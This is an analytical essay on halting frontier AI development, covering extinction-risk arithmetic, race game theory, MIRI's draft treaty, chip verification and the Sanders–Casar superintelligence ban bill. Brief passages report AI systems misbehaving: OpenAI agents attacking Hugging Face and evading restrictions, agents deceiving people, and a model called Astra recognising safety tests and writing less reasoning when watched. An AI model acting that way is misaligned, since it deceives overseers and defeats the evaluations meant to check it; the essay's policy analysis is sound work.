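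Counting future people also makes other threats of extinction more important. Suppose superintelligence would remove a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that a pandemic or nuclear war kills everyone. Each year of a halt would then have to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by another 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary deaths during a halt matter less by comparison when future generations count, but this requirement stays the same, because a pandemic or war that killed everyone would also prevent future births.

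In Binder's model (*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, 2021), people should wait to deploy AGI as long as each year of safety work improves their chances more than that year's other dangers reduce them. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI, though he considered any such estimate very speculative.

AI could also increase the other dangers. Introducing Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Noah Smith fears that AI will kill most people by designing viruses, whether a person or a rogue system releases them. A more capable system might help design a vaccine, but it could also help design the virus, so it isn't clear that building one sooner would make a pandemic less likely.

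### How much safety research would a halt buy?

Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of extinction. Bostrom's rates of progress, which range from zero to 99 per cent a year, are assumptions. Anthropic's automated researchers made measurable progress on known faults, but there is no way to convert their scores into a reduction in that risk.

Some insiders think safety work is falling behind. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei wants AI development paced so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in Noahpinion, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). If they are right, a halt would help even if safety researchers worked no faster, because the systems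 they have to make safe would stop getting more capable.

A halt would probably reduce risk less as it went on. Suppose the first five years cut the risk of extinction by five points and the next five by only one. If superintelligence could prevent all deaths, the deaths during each five-year period would be a loss equivalent to 3.7 points of extinction risk. Only the first period would be worthwhile, and a ten-year halt would do more harm than good overall. A halt of fixed length also couldn't be shortened after an early breakthrough or extended for a promising line of research, though either change might be justified.

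At the other extreme, MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. If superintelligence could prevent all deaths, a fifty-year delay would have to cut the risk by 37 percentage points to be worthwhile. MIRI puts the risk above 90 per cent, so it would easily consider the delay worthwhile, but the delay could not be worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and counts only living people. This is the main reason people who agree that alignment is unsolved can still disagree about a long halt.

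Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responded to Sanders by asking "Pause to do what?" and arguing that halting now could make an AI takeover more likely. Under the bill, the pause would be used to set up a federal regulator with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That would be useful, but a regulator would not solve alignment, so a halt intended to last until alignment is solved would also need to fund research.

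### Would researchers lose the models they need?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that a pause would hold back alignment research because researchers would not have more capable models to study. Her objection has some merit. Anthropic's automated researchers ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If companies had stopped at GPT-4, that model would not exist, and no one could have learned from the Hugging Face attack.

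Researchers would still have plenty to do during a halt on new frontier models. They could keep working with the existing models, which are far more capable than those of 2023, and Wen and colleagues say alignment research has more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Researchers could also study why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did, which wouldn't require building anything more powerful. Belrose's objection would become stronger as a halt went on and researchers ran out of things to learn from old models.

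Bostrom, who develops the objection further, expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers build human-level AI and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his models, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year and much less after that. The best pause once human-level AI exists usually lasts a few months to a few years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards human-level AI and then be ready to stop.

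This plan works only if people can stop and study the system before it can do serious harm. The Hugging Face attack showed that a system can be dangerous as soon as its developers start testing it.

Testing is also getting harder. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Bostrom's rapid gains depend on informative tests and on developers who act on the results, and Astra's release is discouraging on both counts.

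Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, accept that slowing AI could delay new cures, so they want the US to prepare now to slow it and decide later whether to do so. Little would be lost if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. But officials would have to recognise the right moment to act, and recursive self-improvement could leave them very little time.

### Would a halt be followed by a sudden jump?

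During a halt on training new models, companies might still make better chips and find more efficient training methods. Hardware that accumulates this way is called a compute overhang. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, a developer could use 32 times as much after a five-year halt. AI might then improve in one dangerous leap instead of several smaller steps, and society would have less chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. Bostrom adds that in an extreme case, people might eventually be able to run a dangerous model on a home computer, where no government could control it.

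One reply is a worldwide ban that also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms, which Yudkowsky and Soares want. This would shrink the overhang but make the halt more expensive and more intrusive. Another option is to lift the halt in stages, limiting the computing power a developer may use at each stage. That could prevent a sudden jump by anyone who obeyed the limits, but spare hardware would still tempt people to break them.

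Critics also disagree about what would happen to the industry. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of low funding and interest. Companies would then buy far fewer chips, which would reduce the overhang but make the delay longer than legislators intended. A halt might cause a large overhang or an overlong delay, but it is unlikely to cause the worst version of both.

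Supporters of a halt face a similar tension. Semafor notes that people will need more data centres to get the full economic benefit of existing AI. But each data centre that companies build during a halt to run today's models would also give them more computing power to train new ones when it ends.

### Would less careful developers take over?

Castro says that a US ban would not make China stop, so it would give China a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". A halt that stopped only careful developers could even increase the risk. Suppose a careful company had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and a careless one a 15 per cent chance. If the careful company stopped and the careless one went ahead instead, the risk would rise by five percentage points.

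The writer Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about people who already take alignment seriously. According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He opposes telling every concerned company, employee and country to stop on its own, because that would leave fewer careful people in charge if the race continued.

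Zvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that employees who resign and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Coxon's resignation supports the second point, since it got far more attention than most of what campaigners do. Whether the careful company in the example should stop depends on whether stopping would make a wider halt more likely. With these numbers, stopping would need to give a wider halt at least a one in three chance, assuming the halt would remove all the risk.

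Competition also makes careful companies less careful. Rodriguez points out that the rules OpenAI adopted in 2025 let it loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. A law that applied to every company would remove that excuse, at least within one country. Miotti replies to Castro that any American ban must come with an international policy to prevent and deter the development of superintelligence elsewhere.

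Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says the lead is currently only a few months, which is too short for much alignment research. A government moratorium could last longer, but he warns that an exemption for national security might move the work into military projects, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

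A tightly enforced international halt would do most to keep development from moving to less careful places. Bostrom thinks it would also be especially likely to become permanent, since nobody would be left to continue the work, and he fears that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to some sort of global totalitarian system. Having the halt expire unless legislators voted to renew it would reduce the risk of its becoming permanent, but would also give opponents regular chances to end it before anyone had solved alignment.

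## Could a halt hold across companies and countries?

A company or country that stops alone may hand the lead to a rival that carries on, so leaders who would like everyone to stop can still have good reasons to continue. For a halt to last, each side has to believe that the others want to comply or that it would catch them in time if they cheated.

### The race as a game

Game theorists use a payoff table to show how well each side does for every combination of choices. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each stop or continue. A country scores 10 if it builds a safe superintelligence first, 2 if its rival does, 6 if both stop, and 0 if superintelligence kills everyone. If both continue, each is equally likely to build it first. These scores are invented, but their order is plausible for a government that fears its rival.

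Suppose also that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. The table gives the average scores, with A's first.

| 10% risk | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 1.8, 9 |
| A continues | 9, 1.8 | 5.4, 5.4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. It gets 9 instead of 6 if B stops, and 5.4 instead of 1.8 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue and each gets 5.4, although each would have got 6 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that governments could end up in one because the country that gets ahead keeps most of the benefits, while the whole world shares the danger.

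The game changes if both countries put the risk at 50 per cent.

| 50% risk | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A now prefers to stop if B stops, because winning the race is worth only 5. It still prefers to continue if B continues, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. On these scores, A should stop if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to stop. A government that thinks the risk is higher needs less confidence that the other will stop. With a 90 per cent risk, A should stop even if it thinks B is only about 7 per cent likely to do so.

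With these scores, each country is tempted to cheat on a halt until the risk reaches 40 per cent. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent risk is enough to justify a halt, and the first table supports them, since both countries gain if both stop. But two governments that accepted the 10 per cent figure would still be tempted to cheat.

Verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, can reduce that temptation. Suppose inspectors might find a secret project before it succeeds, and sanctions would then cut the cheat's score to 4. At a 10 per cent risk, cheating is no longer the better choice once the inspectors have more than a 60 per cent chance of finding the project. They would have to find it early, because a country that had already built a superintelligence might have little to fear from sanctions.

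### What the companies did

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this from the first table, because a company with a long lead can stop for a while and still be ahead, but one that is level with its rivals risks the worst score by stopping.

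Later that year, companies paused without waiting for their rivals, which might seem to contradict the table. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August, before its 11-day pause in September. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, before the delay it announced in November.

All of these pauses were short compared with a lead of a few months, so the companies lost little of their competitive position. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop while its models were getting around their restrictions, since it could have been liable for whatever they did next. Nobody has tested whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic's change of policy suggests it would not.

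In July, marchers in San Francisco asked AI companies to promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. Under that promise, no company would have to stop first, but each would need to know that the others had really stopped. A government can enforce a halt within its own country by passing a law and inspecting every company. No authority can do this to the United States and China, so they would have to agree to inspect each other.

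### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would join first. Other countries would have a strong incentive to follow, because only members could own large groups of AI chips or buy new chips freely. The two founders would run an executive council, which could add members and would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would set the detailed rules and send inspectors.

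The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer hands over its code and data for review, uses only approved techniques, and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

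The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the upper limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models. Nobody knows how much training would make a system dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a low number and expect negotiators to revise it.

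A limit on training would not work if developers could train in secret, so the agreement also covers chips. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups of chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a hobbyist could not easily break the limit on training.

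The agreement would also restrict research. Governments would ban or monitor work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Each country would set penalties for its own researchers, and American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted subjects.

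A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. If a country refused to join, or cheated, members would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

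Parts of this would be hard for either founder to accept. The United States would lose its lead in AI and have to let Chinese inspectors decide whether American companies could carry out medium-sized training runs. Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the nuclear treaty.

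The draft's rules on suspicious sites also have a weakness. Members can ask for a surprise inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the executive council agrees by consensus. Since the United States and China both sit on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. A government with something to hide might well accept the suspicion a refusal would raise, even though each country would still have its spies and satellites. Negotiators would do better to deny a country a vote on inspections of its own sites.

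### How would countries check?

Inspectors would have to find the chips, make sure they stay where they are, and check what they are running. They would also have to look for undeclared chips.

Tracking new chips is the easiest part of enforcing a halt. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and a single company, ASML, makes a machine that those factories need. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. Existing chips are harder to find because nobody has kept a central record of them, so governments would have to combine sales records, compulsory declarations and police work.

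Once inspectors had located the chips, they could count them, watch the exits and install cameras to help with monitoring between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because training a new model and running an old one both consist of simple arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart favour a method that doesn't require showing inspectors any code. Technicians would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. A group could still answer users' questions, since sending text takes little capacity, but it could contribute little to a large training run, which would require the groups to exchange huge amounts of data. The method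 would fail if developers learned to train with much less communication, and it might also block some legitimate work with images and video.

Inspectors could also check how a data centre's chips are used. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its owner can prove that 700,000 of them went to permitted work. The other 20,000 would be enough for about 7 × 10^22 operations, well short of a prohibited run. But if the owner put 20,000 unexplained hours a month toward the same run, it would reach 10^24 operations in 14 months. Inspectors therefore need to track unexplained hours over years and across sites.

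An owner could prove what its chips did by letting inspectors repeat small samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, though no such data centre exists yet. Engineers could also seal new or existing chips in boxes, each with a secure processor that monitors or limits the chip and destroys it if anyone opens the box. But each country would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design.

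Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | What it could show | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Declared chips are where their owners say | Under a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips cannot take part in a large training run | Under a year |
| Satellite images | Someone is building a large data centre | Under a year |
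| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | People know of a secret project or a false declaration | Under a year |
| Chips that report their location | Nobody has moved them | 2–4 years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | The owner described the work truthfully | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What a chip is doing | 2–5 years |

Apart from satellite images, the verification methods that are nearly ready depend on letting foreigners into buildings or on people being willing to talk. Methods that would preserve more secrecy need years of research. A year after these estimates, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building controls into chips and still expected it to take two to five years. A government that might want a halt in 2030 has good reason to pay for this research now.

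Governments might also fail to agree on a halt even if the technology to verify it were ready. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, as well as consumer graphics chips. The US already restricts exports of AI chips, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking on buyers with video inspections and sudden requests to send a chip back. These checks would help enforce the current rules and show which methods might work for a treaty. They would only detect violations, so someone would still have to respond.

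### Could a country hide a project?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much land and power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect agencies to have real difficulty below 100. Their threshold for declaring chips is 16, so inspectors could easily miss many of the smallest groups the agreement covers.

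A thousand hidden H100s could reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Developers passed that level long ago without building a superintelligence, and a training run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years. So a country could probably break the rules in secret, but it would struggle to catch up with the frontier unless it hid far more chips or learned to use them much more efficiently.

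Whistleblowers could expose projects that satellites miss. Under the draft agreement, members would offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. Someone working on a secret superintelligence might also be afraid of it, which would give them another reason to report it. Whistleblowing would be unreliable in a country that watches its scientists closely and could punish the relatives of anyone who left.

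An open violation might be more dangerous than a secret one. Because the agreement leaves existing chips in place, a country that expelled the inspectors could start a huge training run within days. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. A compromise in the commentary is for the United States and China to install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. Each would then have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

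### Why a fixed limit wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a limit of C operations allows as much training as C × gᵗ operations would have with the methods in use at the start. The quantity C × gᵗ is called effective compute.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. After three years, a developer who obeyed the limit of 10^24 operations could train a model that would originally have taken 27 times as many, or 2.7 × 10^25. To keep the limit equally strict, officials would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^22 and lower the threshold for declaring chips from 16 H100s to less than one.

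A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. This estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent range ran from 5 to 14 months, which makes a very large difference over several years.

| Needed computing power halves every | Growth after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 20 times |
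| 7.6 months (tripling each year) | 3 times | 27 times | 243 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 4,096 times |

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another invention like that could make a limit unsafe before officials had time to change it.

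This is the main reason the draft agreement restricts research. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.3 times, the limit would allow only 2.2 times as much effective compute after three years. But research is much harder to inspect than chips. A large laboratory would be noticeable, but a few people with an unusual idea might need only ordinary computers.

AI systems that do research make this harder still. The agreement lets people run existing models, which Scher and colleagues justified partly by noting that, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That assumption is out of date, because in Anthropic's experiment a year later, agents built on an existing model devised new training methods and tested them without help. Inspectors who found a data centre running old models would now also have to check whether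 those models were being used to find better ways to train new ones.

Officials could respond by limiting what people may do with existing models, but they would then have to monitor far more of the work inside data centres. The longer countries wait to agree to a halt, the more capable those models will be. This is a good argument for acting early, but only for someone who already thinks a halt is necessary.

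### Have bans like this worked before?

Governments and scientists have stopped or restricted dangerous research several times. The cases differ in how much anyone stood to gain by continuing.

In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. The following year scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules, but ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. The pause is an encouraging example of a halt that ended for good reasons, but it lasted only months and involved a small field. Researchers could also test the danger with weakened microbes unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, while nobody knows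 how to make a superintelligence safe to test.

Bans on human cloning have lasted longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed cloning to produce a child, and there has been no confirmed case of it. Countries managed this without a binding worldwide treaty. But most people find the idea of cloning a person repellent, and it offers no military advantage and little profit, whereas a company that built a safe superintelligence could become the richest in history.

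From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. Officials used this pause on gain-of-function research to write a new review process. The pause did not apply to privately funded work or to other countries. A similar cut in public money would hardly affect AI, because private companies pay for most frontier development.

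Nuclear testing is a closer parallel, since it involved rival powers that wanted the technology. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, a numerical limit similar to a compute threshold. These treaties are evidence that rivals can limit a dangerous activity when they can check on each other, but weaker evidence that they would give up the technology itself, since both governments went on building weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

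The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. It came into force in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its main sponsors, yet it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

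American officials had suspected the Soviet programme for years but could not prove it, because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. A frontier data centre is easier to spot. But if training became efficient enough to need only a few racks of chips, an AI treaty would be almost as hard to check as the biological weapons treaty. Scher and colleagues themselves say that precedents show governments can adopt such measures, which does not guarantee that the measures will work.

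### Would China agree?

The Chinese government's public position on limiting AI is mixed, though critics of a halt often assume that China would refuse or cheat. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that AI should always remain under human control, but it also opposed attempts to stop other countries from developing AI or to disrupt the supply of technology. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

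The part of the initiative about human control fits the aims of a halt, but the part about technology conflicts with a treaty that would deny chips to countries outside it. China might still benefit from the chip rules. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so the United States would have to drop many of its current restrictions. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the whole council's approval, so the United States could keep blocking them.

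After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement called it simply an AI dialogue. Neither government agreed to limit anything. Scher and colleagues imagine that a treaty might begin similarly, with emergency contacts. The two countries would then tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs before negotiating any limits. On this view the dialogue is a useful start, but most of the difficult steps remain.

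The US may be at least as reluctant as China. A day after the announcement, Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Each government can point to the other's behaviour as a reason not to stop, as we would expect from the first payoff table. To answer the question about China, campaigners in the US therefore need to persuade their own government to offer a treaty as well as describe one, because nobody can find out whether China would accept a treaty until someone proposes it.

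### Surveillance and force

Even some people who fear superintelligence object to the powers governments would need to prevent it. Officials would track chips, read companies' code, question scientists and punish some kinds of research. Bostrom fears that powers like these could lead to a global totalitarian system. In the US, punishing people for publishing ideas about algorithms could also violate the right to free speech. The government claimed a similar power over nuclear secrets in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

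Scher and colleagues reply that continuing to develop superintelligence threatens freedom more than a halt would. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, and that every commercial nuclear power station in the US has two resident inspectors. Narrow legal powers and international oversight would reduce the danger of abuse.

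This is a strong reply as long as the rules cover only large data centres. Very few people own 16 H100s, and officials could monitor those who do without reading anyone's private messages. But the reply weakens if efficiency keeps improving, because officials might eventually need to monitor home computers to keep the same limit, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A halt could begin as industrial inspection and become mass surveillance after ten or twenty years. Legislators could guard against this by specifying in the law which computers officials may never monitor, but the halt might then fail.

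The threat of force creates a different danger, because a member that wrongly believed it had found a secret project could start a war over an ordinary data centre. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Under the draft agreement, a country that attacks would have to explain its reasons publicly and the council would review them, though perhaps only after the attack. Only members would promise not to retaliate, so a non-member that was attacked would have no reason to hold back.

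The threat of force is also much more credible against a small country than against a founding member of the halt, such as the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. Sanctions and sabotage would give each some influence over the other, but a halt between them would last only while both preferred it to a race.

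## What would the bills before legislators do?

Governments could enforce an international halt only through their own laws, and legislators in the United States and Britain have begun to propose such laws. The most detailed proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on large AI systems of the kind that AI companies already sell.

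### Which systems count as superintelligence?

The sponsors changed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it three weeks later. The earlier version is in Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, and the later one is in their press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | 3 September | 23 September |
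|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Also covered | Systems able to disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The new wording in the first two rows makes the ban narrower, and it could determine whether OpenAI's best model is legal. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. The term usually means AI that is about as capable as a person at most mental work. If Brockman is right, the first definition would ban Astra because it matches people across a broad range of tasks. The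 second would ban it only if it were better than people in most domains. Executives have reasons to exaggerate their products' abilities, but a prosecutor could still quote Brockman's statement.

Neither version specifies which people to compare the system with, and the answer matters as much as the choice between "match" and "exceed".

| Compared with | "Match or exceed" across a broad range | "Exceeds" across most domains |
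|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Frontier models probably qualify already | Arguable, depending on which domains count |
| The best expert in each field | Arguable, since models match experts only in some fields | No current model is likely to qualify |

If the domains are things people do at a computer, such as translating, programming and answering exam questions, today's models easily beat an average adult at many of them. They do much worse if the domains include managing staff or learning a new job over several months. US courts can strike down a criminal law when ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, so the sponsors would be wise to name a comparison group and some tests. Developers would then know how capable a system they could legally build, which is a drawback if the tests miss something.

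The last row of the first table covers systems that are dangerous without being better than people at most things. Nobody has shown that a current model could overthrow a government. But "undermining" one is much easier, since a model that floods an election with false information arguably does so. The sponsors left that word out of their later release.

An older Senate bill defines superintelligence more strictly. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025 to require developers to put advanced systems through federal testing. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a system counts as superintelligence under that bill only if it has, or could easily be given, every characteristic on a list. For example, it must be able to work on its own for long stretches in open-ended environments and match or exceed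 people across most domains or tasks. Sanders and Casar's first summary used some of the same phrases but dropped the list. Requiring every characteristic makes the law less likely to cover an ordinary chatbot by accident, but a developer could avoid the law by leaving out just one.

### The banned precursors

The bill also covers systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", because regulators who wait for proof that a system is superintelligent may find out too late to act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three of these: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

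Accounts differ on how strict these rules are. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with the characteristics. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, writes that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. According to the sponsors' release, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or defying commands to shut down. A developer whose model showed one of these might therefore have to fix the model rather than destroy it.

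If the bill does ban systems that can deceive people, it would cover far more existing models than its definition of superintelligence does. OpenAI's agents deceived people in July, and any model that can write a convincing villain is also able to lie. The ban on helping to design weapons has a similar problem, because a model that explains chemistry well gives some help to anyone trying to design one. Both rules would need a measurable limit, such as how much a model improves a novice's chances of making a weapon, or how often it misleads users in tests.

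Self-modification is a better target because a regulator can check whether a company lets its AI systems change their own training without a person's approval, and can do so without judging the model's intent. The rule would still have to distinguish this from routine automation, since programmers already use AI to write much of the code that trains new models.

### The pause above 10^25 operations

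The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy one that was not already on the market. People could keep using models that companies had already released.

This threshold would cover every leading American model. The first model above it was GPT-4, released in March 2023. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30, from 12 developers, and companies have released many more since. The threshold would not cover DeepSeek-R1, which took less than half as many operations to train as the threshold allows. An American company could therefore legally train a model of that size during the pause, provided it had none of the banned capabilities. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training such a model, because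 its limit is ten times lower.

The secretary in charge of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which is necessary because better training methods make any fixed limit weaker over time. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets the threshold at 10^26 and makes it harder to change. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. That would prevent an official from quietly raising the limit to please the industry, but it would also delay lowering the limit after a breakthrough in efficiency.

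Banning modification could make existing models less safe. If users discovered that a released model would help them attack a power grid, the developer could withdraw it or put a filter in front of it but, as The Standard describes the rule, could not retrain it to refuse. The rule would also stop researchers from trying new alignment methods on the largest models. In Anthropic's August experiment, one model retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, which was almost certainly above the threshold. An exception for supervised safety work would deal with both problems, but companies would be tempted to describe other work as safety research.

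The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. That is easier to check than a scientific consensus, but it is a strange measure of safety because the pause could end without progress in alignment. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, the department took over most of its 22 existing agencies within about four months, but the Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to start largely from nothing. A president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by not nominating anyone to run it, while one who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules.

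### Charters, prison and treaties

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department. The department would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". The test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would not have needed approval, because OpenAI had not released the model, but the department could have demanded to see OpenAI's safeguards when it reviewed the development plan.

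Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so an engineer who had no reason to expect a superintelligence would have a defence, but one who had read the warnings and carried on might not. For companies, the sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to close.

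Prison terms might do more than fines to deter a company that expects to earn billions, because they are harder to treat as a business expense. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would charge at least $1 million for each day of a violation, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). That minimum comes to $365 million a year, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. But the threat of prison might also make staff afraid to report a violation they had taken part in, unless the law protected people who came forward.

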